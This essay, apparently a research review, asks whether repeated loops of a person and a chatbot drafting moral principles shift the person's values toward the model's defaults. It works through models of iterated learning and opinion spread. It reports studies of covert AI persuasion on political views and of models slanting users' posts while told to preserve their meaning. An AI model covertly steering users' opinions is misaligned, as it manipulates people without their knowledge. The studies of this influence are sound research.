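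Glickman and Sharot focused mainly on the answers people gave before seeing the AI's, because any bias in these must have come from earlier rounds. Before working with the AI, participants called 49.9 percent of the sets sad. The figure was 50.7 percent in the first block of rounds with the AI and 61.4 percent in the last, about three quarters of the way from their starting point to the AI's rate. With human partners, the bias didn't grow.

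This was partly because the human partners were less biased than the AI, but people also gave more weight to an answer they believed came from AI. Participants changed their answer 11 percent of the time when a human partner disagreed with them and 33 percent of the time when the AI did. When participants saw human answers labeled as AI, they changed theirs 32 percent of the time.

In another experiment, participants estimated what share of moving dots went to the right. A biased AI system made their estimates more biased, and an accurate one made them more accurate by a similar amount, but participants thought the accurate system had influenced them more than the biased one. People's impressions were also a poor guide to the AI's influence in the conversations about morals and values. Teng's participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the one that talked about pets,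 and the ratings that Rahman's participants gave their chatbots didn't predict whose values shifted.

Glickman and Sharot could tell learning from bias because their questions about faces and dots had correct answers, but no such answer is available for Ruth's verdict on the wedding. Participants also had no firm convictions about the faces, just as people in the earlier chains had none about the bars. They judged 300 sets of faces with the AI, while Ruth might go through ten cycles. The experiment shows that small influences can build up in people's own judgments, but the rate may be very different for moral views.

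A field experiment on political views found much less accumulation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single conversation moved it by 21.

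This is reassuring about ordinary chatbot use, but less so about a loop. The hidden arguments appeared only when the topic arose, and people may rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot. Every cycle of Ruth's loop is about lying. She gives the subject about as much attention as people did in the single conversation, but, as in the eight weeks, nobody tells her that the model may be influencing her. The experiment didn't test that combination.

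### No known test of the full loop

No known experiment has run two or more full cycles in which a model writes principles from people's judgments, the people revise them, and the revised principles go back to the model. People have revised stories in chains with AI writers, but the stories weren't about the revisers' own values. Moral Graph Elicitation stops after one pass, and the experiments on carry-over used conversations rather than written principles. It is therefore an open question whether such a loop drifts toward the model's defaults, and the evidence on its separate steps can only suggest an answer.

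The closest design comes from a different field. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate study ideas generated by a language model. Zhang and colleagues then adjusted the system to match those ratings, used it to select new ideas and asked the same researchers to rate them, typically about three weeks later. But the model didn't write down the researchers' standards, so they had nothing to revise.

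In both rounds, the researchers also rated one human-written idea that stayed the same. The adjusted system seemed to choose better ideas, but the gain disappeared once Zhang and colleagues allowed for changes in how people rated the unchanged idea. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance, and individual ratings varied much more. The reliability of these ratings was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same rating twice. The importance people placed on qualities such as originality and feasibility stayed stable, so their standards may have been more stable than their ratings.

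Noise on this scale would make carry-over very hard to measure in one person. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an individual's rating must change by about 4.4 points out of 10 before we can be confident that the change is real. Ruth's move from 8 to 7.4 would be far too small to detect. Averages are more precise, but if moral ratings were equally noisy, a study would need about 480 people to estimate their average change to within 0.2 points, and more to compare them with a control group.

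The same noise could imitate an effect. At a reliability of 0.59, a rating 3 points below the average would be expected to rise by about 1.2 points the next time, without any influence:

3 × (1 − 0.59) = 1.2

That is close to the 1.25 points by which Teng's participants became stricter. Moral ratings may be more reliable than ratings of research ideas, and people who answer again after five minutes will often remember what they said. But if someone's first verdicts happened to be unusually lenient, a return to their usual view could look like drift toward strictness.

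Retained judgments have the same problem, because keeping Ruth's first six also keeps whatever was accidental in them. On another day, she might have called the lie on the eve of the wedding wrong from the start. A researcher could separate this variation from the model's influence by having her judge a few extra lies in every cycle without ever discussing them with the model, and by having other people repeat all the judgments without a model.

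## Where a loop of person and model settles

A chain of identical learners ends at the prior they share, but Ruth and the model start with different priors. In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018) simulated chains of learners who disagree at the start and found that these chains often don't end halfway between the learners' priors, so the loop between Ruth and the model may not either.

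### Chains of learners who disagree

In one simulation, each learner saw ten sentences of an artificial language, some of which followed a grammatical rule, and then produced ten sentences for the next learner. Half the learners expected 67 percent of sentences to follow the rule, and the other half expected 9 percent. When a chain contained only one group, the share of sentences that followed the rule settled at that group's expectation. In mixed chains it settled at 27 percent, below the 38 percent average of the two expectations.

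The two groups differed in how firmly they held their prior expectations. The first group's expectations carried as much weight as three sentences, so the ten sentences the group saw easily outweighed them. The second group's expectations carried as much weight as eleven. In the mixed chains, the rate at which the first group followed the rule fell from 67 to 36 percent, while the second group's rate rose only from 9 to 17.5 percent.

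In another simulation, jurors vote in turn, and each can see the previous juror's vote. Half lean slightly toward the defendant and ignore that vote. The other half lean slightly toward the plaintiff and treat it as 90 percent reliable. On its own, the first group would vote for the plaintiff 40 percent of the time in the long run and the second group 67 percent, an average of 54 percent. Navarro and colleagues report 43 percent for the mixed jury, though their formulas give about 45. The result is closer to the first group's rate because jurors who ignore the previous vote have more influence.

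The second group's 67 percent is also higher than its prior of 60 percent, because its members count the same evidence twice. They all heard the same trial, but each treats the previous vote as new information. A model could make the same mistake with Ruth. A clause the model had written helped change her mind about the wedding, but the model would treat her new verdict as independent evidence that she is strict.

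Navarro and colleagues also tested the idea with 320 people in the United States and Australia. Before Australia's 2016 election, they asked participants who would win, given a recommendation of one of four names from a friend who had been drinking. About 60 percent of the Americans took the friend's advice, while most Australians chose Malcolm Turnbull whatever the friend said. The researchers then linked the recorded answers into chains. Turnbull became the most common answer when only 10 to 20 percent of the people in a chain were Australian.

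The Americans had good reason to yield, since the Australians knew more about the subject. But the mathematics is the same if the firmer learner is merely stubborn. So where Ruth's loop settles will depend on how firmly she and the model each hold their views, whether or not either has better grounds.

### A person and a model in turn

The artificial-language simulation follows a simple rule that also works for the loop. A learner's prior acts like a number of imaginary cases seen in advance. Call this number k, the strength of the prior, and let m be the share of those cases that have some property. The learner then sees n real cases, of which a share x have the property. Adding the two sets together gives the learner's average output:

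average output = (k × m + n × x) / (k + n)

For the first group of language learners, k is 3 and m is two thirds. For the second, k is 11 and m is one eleventh. If x is the long-run share in a mixed chain, it must equal the average of the two groups' outputs:

x = ½ × [(2 + 10x) / 13 + (1 + 10x) / 21]

This gives x = 0.27, as in the simulation. Putting 0.27 back into each group's formula gives its 36 and 17.5 percent.

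In the loop, the property can be that a lie is wrong. Nobody has measured the strength of a person's or a model's prior about lies, so the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that Ruth would call 30 percent of a set of lies wrong if she judged them alone, and that the model's prior is 80 percent. Both priors have a strength of 10. In each cycle, the model writes a principle from 20 of Ruth's verdicts. Ruth applies the principle to 20 lies and gives the results the same weight as 20 verdicts from another person. If r is the share of lies that Ruth calls wrong and s is the share that the principle forbids, then

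s = (10 × 0.8 + 20r) / 30

r = (10 × 0.3 + 20s) / 30

Both equations hold when r is 0.50 and s is 0.60. Ruth ends up calling half of the lies wrong, and the model's principle is more lenient than its prior. The average of the two shares is 0.55, halfway between the priors, because the priors are equally strong.

The loop settles quickly. Ruth and the model each pass on two thirds of any difference in what they receive, so 4/9 of the difference (2/3 × 2/3) remains after a full cycle. If Ruth starts with her own verdicts, her share rises from 0.30 to 0.41, 0.46, 0.48 and 0.49. If she starts from a very strict principle she found online, her share falls toward 0.50 at the same rate.

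The next table varies the strength of Ruth's prior and keeps the model's at 10.

| Strength of Ruth's prior | Ruth's verdicts settle at | The principle settles at | Weight of the model's prior in Ruth's verdicts | Share of a starting difference left after one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 77% | 61% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 40% | 44% |
| 40 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 14% | 22% |

Ruth's verdicts settle at a weighted average of her prior and the model's. With a strength of 10, her prior has a weight of 60 percent, so the loop shrinks the difference between two people with that strength to 60 percent of its original size. If Tom has the same strength and a prior of 0.5, he settles at 0.62, and the gap between him and Ruth falls from 0.20 to 0.12. If both have a strength of only 2, the gap falls to 23 percent of its original size.

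A person can hold some views more firmly than others. Ruth may be certain that it is wrong to take credit for a teammate's analysis but unsure about the lie on the eve of the wedding. The loop would then change her verdict on the lie much more than her verdict on taking credit.

Judging more lies in each cycle protects Ruth at first. After five cycles, her share would be 0.39 with 200 verdicts per cycle, compared with 0.50 with 20. But with 200 it would eventually reach 0.54, because Ruth and the model would each give more weight to what they receive. Navarro and colleagues likewise found in simulations that learners who passed on more data became more alike, and that those with weak priors moved the most.

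The rule simplifies the loop by reducing each principle to the share of lies it forbids, although two principles could forbid the same share for different reasons. It also describes only averages. If Ruth and the model draw their answers at random from their posteriors, as the simulated learners did, her share in a single cycle varies around 0.50 with a standard deviation of about 0.18, so it could easily be 0.3 or 0.7. And a model that always wrote the most probable principle might jump from one principle to another instead of moving gradually.

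### When part of each change lasts

So far, Ruth has started every cycle with her original prior of 0.3. With carry-over, her view instead moves a fixed share of the way toward her verdicts in each cycle.

Ruth's view then stops moving only when her verdicts match it, which requires the principle to match it too. The principle can match her verdicts only at the model's prior, so her view ends at 0.8. This holds for any carry-over above zero, however small.

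The size of the carry-over affects how long this takes. In the example, her verdicts are about 40 percent of the way from her own view to 0.8. With a carry-over of 10 percent, her view moves about 4 percent of the remaining gap per cycle, so half the original gap closes in about 17 cycles. The exact figure is 19 if she starts with her own verdicts, because the principle needs a few cycles to become stricter.

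| Carry-over | Ruth's own view after 5 cycles | After 10 cycles | After 20 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| One third | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| All | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

After five cycles at a carry-over of 10 percent, Ruth's own view would be that 38 percent of the lies are wrong, instead of 30 percent, and she might not notice the change.

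The end point of 0.8 also requires that nothing else influences her. Friends, books and her own experience might pull her back toward her original view. If they closed 4 percent of the distance back to 0.3 in every cycle, and the carry-over were 10 percent, she would settle at 0.55. Experiments have measured anything from no lasting change to a complete one, so we can't say which row of the table is realistic.

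Now suppose instead that Ruth doesn't adapt but the chatbot does, storing Ruth's verdicts and moving its prior toward them after each cycle. By the same reasoning, the loop can settle only at her 0.3. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves a similar result for retraining. If developers repeatedly train a model on its own outputs, keeping only those that people with fixed preferences select, its outputs all come to satisfy those preferences equally well and as fully as possible.

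When both the person and the model adapt, the outcome depends on where they start and how fast each one moves. If Ruth's view and the model's prior move at the same slow rate, they meet near 0.55. If the model's prior moves three times as fast as her view, they meet a little above 0.4.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a loop in which users choose among a model's outputs, developers retrain the model on those choices, and the users' preferences shift toward what the new model produces. An output with a large enough advantage at the start eventually replaces all the others, so the result depends on the starting point. If the developers mix in enough fixed reference data at every round, the system reaches the same end point from any start. Ruth's original judgments could serve as this reference data.

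### Keeping the original judgments

Suppose that Ruth judged 40 lies before she saw any principle and called 30 percent of them wrong. In every cycle, the model receives these retained judgments along with her latest 20 verdicts:

s = (10 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.3 + 20r) / 70

Without carry-over, her verdicts now settle at 0.36 instead of 0.50. With carry-over, they settle at 0.40 instead of 0.80.

| Retained judgments | Ruth settles at, without carry-over | Ruth settles at, with lasting carry-over |
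|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| 40 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

Retained judgments help most when there is carry-over. The loop then settles at the share the model would infer from the retained judgments alone, (8 + 12) / (10 + 40) = 0.40. Her latest verdicts don't affect this share, because by then they only repeat what the principle forbids.

In one long chat, the model might see every verdict Ruth has given. As the verdicts accumulate, the model's prior counts for less. Suppose she starts with 20 verdicts and adds 20 in each cycle, with no carry-over. Her share rises to 0.41 in the first cycle, falls to 0.36 by the tenth and slowly approaches 0.30. With carry-over, accumulating verdicts gives less protection against the model's prior, since the later verdicts already reflect the model's influence.

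Research on retraining gives some support for keeping original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained a series of small language models on children's stories, with each model writing new stories for the next. The models got steadily worse at predicting real text when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed as good or improved when the researchers added the new stories to the originals.

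For a simpler statistical model, they calculated how the error grows. If E is the error after the first round, then after n rounds it is

with replacement: E × n

with accumulation: E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After ten rounds, the error is 10 times E if each round's data replace the earlier data, and 1.55 times E if the data accumulate. With accumulation, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times E. The data added in round n make up 1/n of the total, so new errors have less and less effect.

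More data alone wasn't enough to produce this benefit. When the researchers replaced the original stories with an equally large set written only by models, performance still declined, though more slowly. *Collapse or Thrive* confirms that models deteriorate when synthetic data replace real data.

Even with accumulation, the error in a model that generated faces rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. A rare exception in Ruth's judgments might be lost in the same way. The comparison with her loop is limited, because the formulas describe random errors that build up, whereas she faces a steady pull in one direction.

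Griffiths and Kalish assumed in their proof that the things people talk about give them no reason to expect one language over another. In *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, Perfors and Navarro (2011) dropped this assumption and studied chains in which outside information enters at every step. If each learner sees a representative sample of the world, the chain settles approximately at the prior updated by that sample, instead of at the prior itself.

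In a test of this, people learned made-up words for 36 squares of different sizes and shades, and each person then named the squares for the next participant. The squares fell into small and large groups in one condition, meaning groups of small squares and large squares, and into dark and light groups in the other. After 20 people, the words divided the squares mainly by size in the first condition and mainly by shade in the second. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, the words scored about 0.70 for the expected division and 0.07 for the other one. There were only two chains in each condition, but all four showed this pattern.

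The participants never saw the original words again, but seeing the same kinds of squares was enough to change where the chain ended. In Ruth's loop, which lies are on the list could therefore matter even if the model retains none of her verdicts. A list of kind lies to friends would draw attention to different distinctions than a list of lies told by managers.

Keeping Ruth's old judgments in the model's input also pulls her verdicts away from her new view when she really changes her mind. Suppose a friend's experience convinces her that 60 percent of the lies are wrong, and nothing carries over from the loop. With the 40 old judgments still in the input, her verdicts would settle at 0.48, well below 0.60. Without them, her verdicts would settle at 0.68, which is closer but too strict.

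### Choosing among the model's drafts

Ruth edits the model's drafts, but a busier user might only accept or reject them. Suppose the model offers one of three principles in each cycle, and the user either accepts it or keeps the current one. How often the model offers each principle doesn't depend on which one the user has.

| Principle | Share of the model's drafts | User's acceptance rate | Long-run share of cycles with this principle | Long-run share if the model offered all three equally often |
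|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Moderate | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Lenient | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

To get the long-run shares, we first find the probability of each switch by multiplying how often the model offers the new principle by how often the user accepts it. A user who has the strict principle switches to the lenient one with probability 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, and switches back with probability 0.80 × 0.2 = 0.16. In the long run, both switches happen equally often, so the user's time at the strict and lenient principles is in the ratio 0.16 to 0.045. We find the ratios for the other pairs in the same way, and since the shares add up to 1, these ratios determine each share.

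The strict principle, which this user likes least, is in force more than half the time, even though the user rejects about 70 percent of all drafts and might feel in control. If the model never offered the lenient principle, the user could never choose it. If the model offered it in 5 percent of drafts, the user would need 45 drafts to have a 90 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

Repeated choices can reveal the chooser's own preferences if the model's defaults don't determine the options. *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2024) describes a method that psychologists first used with people. A program makes a random change to an object, and the participant picks either the old or the new version. If the program proposes each change as often as its reverse, and people pick each version in proportion to how well it fits what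 they have in mind, the sequence of picks settles at the distribution in their minds. A model's drafts don't meet the first condition. In the table, the model proposes the strict principle to someone who has the lenient one 16 times as often as it proposes the lenient principle to someone who has the strict one.

The outcome is more extreme if every learner always picks the most probable hypothesis. In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues analyzed such chains with a filter added to remove unsuitable hypotheses. They argue that the chain ends at a hypothesis with the highest prior among those that pass the filter. If the user in the example never accepted the strict principle, such a chain would end at the moderate one, even though the user prefers the lenient one, because the model's prior for the lenient one is lower.

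Researchers tested the theory with language models that had to work out which objects turn on a light. Each model inferred a rule from examples and used it to write examples for the next step. To create a bias, they named one object "screen" and told the model to turn off the screen after the experiment. The original examples fit a rule that listed the screen as "off" just as well as one that listed it as undetermined.

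The filter compared each new rule with the original examples and had the model correct it. With GPT-3.5, the filter raised the number of original examples the final rule explained from 4.8 to 7.7 out of 8. But the share of final rules with the screen "off" rose from 70 to 80 percent, and the filter didn't reduce this share in any of the four models. There were only ten rules per model, so the small increases may be due to chance. Still, the result fits the case of the friend's dog, where the judgments Ruth kept couldn't limit the model's bias either.

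A filter aimed at the bias worked better. In another task, models invented acronyms over several steps and increasingly chose common words. When half of the first examples were common words, their share rose to 96 percent without a filter, but stayed at 50 percent when the researchers passed only examples with uncommon words to the next step. Ruth could similarly reject every draft with a clause about what the listener wants, but she would first have to notice that the clause keeps appearing.

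The company behind the model can restrict her options before she sees any draft, through the outputs it selects for training. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models a loop in which a model's owner selects outputs for training and the public then selects among the new model's outputs. If the owner's favorite outputs and the public's don't overlap, only the owner's favorites survive in the long run, and the public's preferences determine which of those remain. This result assumes endless retraining and fixed preferences, so it is an extreme case.

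An experiment on story writing suggests that editing gives people much more influence than commenting. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had stories written in steps, with a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. People took over one type of step, and GPT-4 Turbo did the rest. The researchers measured how much the final stories differed from others written in the same way.

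| Steps done by people | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|
| None | 0.19 |
| Reviews | 0.21 |
| First draft | 0.28 |
| Plan | 0.36 |
| Revisions | 0.40 |
| All | 0.53 |

Reviewers could only give advice, which the model could ignore, and the stories they reviewed were hardly more diverse than those written entirely by AI. People who revised the text themselves had the largest effect, partly because no model changed it afterward. Human plans and drafts lost influence as the model revised, though plans kept more of it than drafts did. If principles behave like stories, Ruth would keep more influence by rewriting the final sentence than by telling the model that it is too strict. Writing the first principle herself might also help, but she would still need to check how the model changes it.

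### What a crossed experiment should show

These calculations lead to predictions for an experiment that crosses people, models and starting principles. The researchers would recruit people with lenient and strict views on lying, and choose one model that is lenient by default and one that is strict. They would randomly assign each person to a model and to a lenient or strict starting principle, and everyone would then go through the loop several times.

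Suppose that the two groups of people start 0.20 apart in the share of lies they call wrong, that the models' priors are 0.40 apart, and that all the priors have a strength of 10. The table shows how far apart people's verdicts should be after many cycles. One comparison is between groups that start with different views but use the same model, and the other is between groups that start with the same view but use different models.

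| Type of loop | Difference between the two groups of people | Difference due to the model |
|---|---|---|
| No carry-over | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Lasting carry-over | 0 | 0.40 |
| No carry-over, 40 retained judgments | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Lasting carry-over, 40 retained judgments | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Only the model adapts | 0.20 | 0 |

A real experiment would be much shorter, so carry-over might be hard to detect from the verdicts people give while using the principle. After five cycles, these verdicts should differ between models by 0.16 without carry-over and by 0.18 with a carry-over of 10 percent. But if people then judged lies without seeing the principle, the difference should be zero without carry-over and about 0.06 with it. The researchers would therefore need to collect both kinds of verdict.

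The model's effect should also be larger for people who are less sure of their views. Without carry-over, people using the two models should end up 0.31 apart if the strength of their prior is 2, and 0.06 apart if it is 40. Researchers could test this by asking people how certain they are before the first cycle. If certain and uncertain people moved equally far, either the rule behind all these numbers would be wrong or people's stated certainty would be a poor measure of how firmly they hold a view.

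Randomly assigning people to two different models also separates the models' influence from that of reflection, because any difference between the groups would have to come from the models. If both groups became stricter by the same amount, the cause could be reflection or a default that both models share.

The effect of the starting principle should fade quickly, with less than 2 percent remaining after five cycles at a strength of 10 and without carry-over. If people who began with the strict principle were still clearly stricter than those who began with the lenient one, the loop might have got stuck on its first principle, or the person and the model might be adapting to each other, as in the analysis by Wei and colleagues. To find out which, the researchers could give people who seem stuck a very different principle. A loop that was only stuck might then settle somewhere new at once,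 while people whose own views had changed should drift back toward their new views.

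## Whether many people's values become more alike

Millions of people may use the same model. In the alternating-chain calculation, if Ruth and her brother Tom have priors as strong as the model's, sharing a model shrinks the gap between them to 60 percent of its original size. Nobody has measured this effect for moral principles. Rahman and colleagues found no convergence in which values people put first after conversations with chatbots. Evidence about larger groups comes mostly from simulations, chat logs, edited posts and stories.

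### When the model also learns from its users

People could become more alike even if the model had no default of its own. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a group in which one AI system advises many people and also learns from them. Each person estimates the same unknown number by combining their own noisy measurements with the AI's estimate, while the AI combines everyone's estimates and reports the result.

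The people treat the AI's report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it. The AI makes the same mistake about them. A piece of evidence that travels from the AI to the people and back therefore counts again, with its weight multiplied by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

Here N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person, and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI. A trust of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. If the product (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 0.9, old evidence loses weight each time it is repeated back, and new measurements eventually correct the group. If the product is 1.1, old evidence gains weight exponentially, new measurements can't outweigh it, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 when both kinds of trust exceed 0.1. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust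 each voice less as a group grows, so a huge number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in.

In this model, early errors determine where the group ends up. Ruth and Tom could therefore come to agree on a view that neither they nor the AI favored at first. But this requires the AI to carry something from one person to the other. A language model with fixed weights doesn't do that across separate chats, so the feedback would have to come from retraining. A chatbot that adapts to Ruth alone has only one person to learn from, and the product then exceeds 1 only if at least one side trusts the other more than itself.

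Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 copies of GPT-4.1-nano played people with opinions from a Reddit debate forum, for example on whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an authority that read all the opinions and broadcast a summary. On each of four topics, the group's opinions converged near one end of the scale. But all the copies came from one model, so the simulations can't separate the effect of this feedback from an ordinary drift toward that model's default.

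The real-world data are 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. The researchers extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured how closely related they were, focusing on the 2.5 percent that had most to do with morality, politics or religion. Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among people who used GPT-4 and rose among those who used GPT-3.5.

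The researchers could test three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, and the trend in diversity turned downward at each one. They also followed the most active 1 percent of users and allowed for differences between them. Diversity again fell with each new version on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occur. A new version might be better at some tasks and attract more requests of that kind. The measure also covers the topics people write about, not which side they take. If Ruth and Tom both asked about white lies every week, their messages would look alike even if they disagreed about every case.

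### A slant in edited posts

A model can also affect people who never use it, if they read what others wrote with its help. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models from five families improve people's social media posts, or turn their arguments into posts, on 13 contested topics. They instructed the models to preserve the writer's voice and meaning, then used software to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor).

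The researchers kept only edits that stayed on the writer's side of the question, because few people would publish a post that contradicted their views. The models still shifted the posts in consistent directions. In the main test, Gemma 3 made posts more favorable to every topic except atheism. Those topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so part of the slant may come from a general tendency to write positively.

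The slant in a model's edits correlated at 0.41 with the opinion it gave when asked directly, so stated opinions account for only about 17 percent of the variation in slant. The models spoke well of atheism, for example, but edited posts against it. Asking a model what it thinks of white lies would therefore be an unreliable way to predict how it will edit Ruth's principle.

To see what such edits might do to a population, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended a standard model of how opinions spread. Each person repeatedly combines their original opinion with the edited opinions they read:

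new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average edited opinion

edited opinion = m × opinion + (1 − m) × ν

In these formulas, λ is the person's stubbornness, ν is the opinion that the AI leaves unchanged, and 1 − m is how strongly it pulls other opinions toward ν. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced, the average opinion shifts in the long run by the effect of a single edit multiplied by

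(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ) × (1 − m))

If the average tolerance for lies is 6 out of 10, ν is 2, m is 0.9 and λ is 0.3, one round of edits lowers the average by 0.4 points. The multiplier is 0.7 / 0.37, or about 1.9, so the long-run shift is about 0.76 points. The researchers also simulated a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60 percent of whom let Gemma 3 edit their posts, and found a shift of up to 8.9 times the effect of a single edit.

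Such a shift need not make people more alike. If Ruth starts at 8 and Tom at 4, and both read the same mix of posts, the formulas give these results:

| | Ruth | Tom | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| In the long run, without AI edits | 6.6 | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| In the long run, with AI edits | 5.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 |

The gap between Ruth and Tom shrinks because they listen to other people. The edits make both of them stricter by the same amount, so they don't change the gap. A survey that measured only whether people's values had become more alike would not detect this shift toward strictness. The opinions in these simulations are hypothetical, though, because the researchers measured only the slant of the edits, not whether reading them changed anyone's mind.

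### Stories written by people and AI

Li and colleagues' writing experiment had 333 participants and 427 stories on four prompts. The stories written entirely by AI were the least diverse, but readers rated them more creative than the stories written entirely by people (5.10 versus 4.35 on a 7-point scale).

Human planning and revision restored the most diversity, but the stories that people revised had the lowest average creativity rating of any mixed chain (4.54), although the difference from the all-AI stories could be due to chance. When people did the planning, creativity stayed close to the all-AI level.

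About 44 percent of the AI writers' edits were paraphrases, while people more often removed or transformed parts of the plot. Two separate AI chains ended up with a story about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the daughter he lost, and further revision changed little except the wording. If the same happens with principles, the first draft would largely determine what many people's principles have in common, and later AI revisions would leave that content in place.

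Stories are weak evidence about values, however, because the participants were trying to be creative, not to say what they believed. Two very different plots can have the same moral. Ruth and Tom could also accept the same sentence about kind lies and still disagree about which lies are kind. To find out whether their values had become more alike, someone would have to ask them both about the same lies, without the principle in front of them.

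### Whether switching models would help

Ruth and Tom might keep more of their differences if they used different companies' models, depending on how much those models differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. The average similarity between different models' answers was 71 to 82 percent. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. The researchers warn that combining several models may not produce real diversity.

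Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that any two answers to the same request will be somewhat similar. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas, the typical similarity was about 70 percent, and 20 to 32 percent of the pairs exceeded 80 percent. Pairs in the original study exceeded 80 percent two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. But neither team collected human answers to the same requests, so we don't know whether people would have been more original.

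The newer study doesn't show that the models are diverse either. In its test of 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5 percent of the answers about time compared it to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics, and changing the prompt made answers more diverse. A user may therefore get more variety by asking for several different principles than by switching models and asking for a single principle again.

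Similarity in moral choices is more relevant here. Huang, Qin and colleagues (*Knowing But Not Doing*, 2026) gave ten models, five American and five Chinese, 3,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Each possible action expressed one of ten basic values, such as security or benevolence, and the researchers counted how often each model chose each value. The counts for every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or higher. Among 47 Americans, correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

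That contrast arises partly because each person judged only about 110 dilemmas, whereas most models answered 15,000 questions in five different wordings. The share of a person's choices that goes to one value therefore has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, compared with about a quarter of a point for a model. When people saw the same question twice, they gave the same answer only 69 percent of the time. So some of the variety among people is noise. The average profile of the 47 people also had a correlation of 0.99 with that of the models, which suggests that the models favor much the same values as these people do on average.

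Other comparisons suggest larger differences between models' values and people's. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. The models clustered tightly at the edge of the range of human values, and most were further from the nearest country than any two countries were from each other. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) reports that three leading models gave more individualist advice on personal dilemmas than survey answers from ten countries would suggest. The slant was almost the same size in Claude and GPT-5.4 and smaller in Gemini. On moral verdicts, Machidon and colleagues found slightly more agreement among leading models (91 percent) than among people (88 percent).

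But models differ more when values conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) presented twelve models with more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between values, and found consistent differences between model families. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), models' priorities in medical decisions varied about as much as physicians' did. That paper adds that each patient still encounters only the model used where they are treated.

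These results fit together if models share broad priorities but settle hard conflicts differently. The lie on the eve of the wedding is a hard conflict, so a second model might well offer Ruth another principle, but any slant the two models share would remain. Suppose one model's default is 2, the other's is 3, and the model's prior gets 40 percent of the weight in Ruth's verdicts. Starting from 8, she would settle at 5.6 with the first model and 6.0 with the second. Switching to the second model would recover only 0.4 of the 2.4 points she had moved.

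### Agreement through reflection alone

Careful thinking might also make people's values more alike. In the story experiment, the all-human chains lost 0.11 points of diversity between the first draft and the final revision. For moral views, the best evidence comes from formal models of reflective equilibrium, the process of adjusting principles and judgments to fit each other.

In the model by Beisbart and colleagues, a person holds a set of commitments, which are the statements they accept, and a theory, which is a set of principles. A score rates the two together:

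score = a × account + b × systematicity + c × faithfulness

Account measures how well the theory's implications match the commitments. Systematicity is higher when fewer principles imply more. Faithfulness measures how many of the original commitments remain, so it serves much the same purpose as retained judgments in Ruth's loop. The weights a, b and c add up to 1.

The person first picks the theory that scores best with their current commitments, then keeps that theory and picks the commitments that score best with it. They alternate between these steps until neither changes anything. The process always stops because the score never falls and there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments.

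Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives an example with three judgments. A judge may not frame an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five. A bystander may not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five. The first and last judgments fit the principle that we must let five people die if saving them requires killing one, but this principle forbids diverting the trolley. With weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the process ends with the person accepting the principle and giving up the second judgment.

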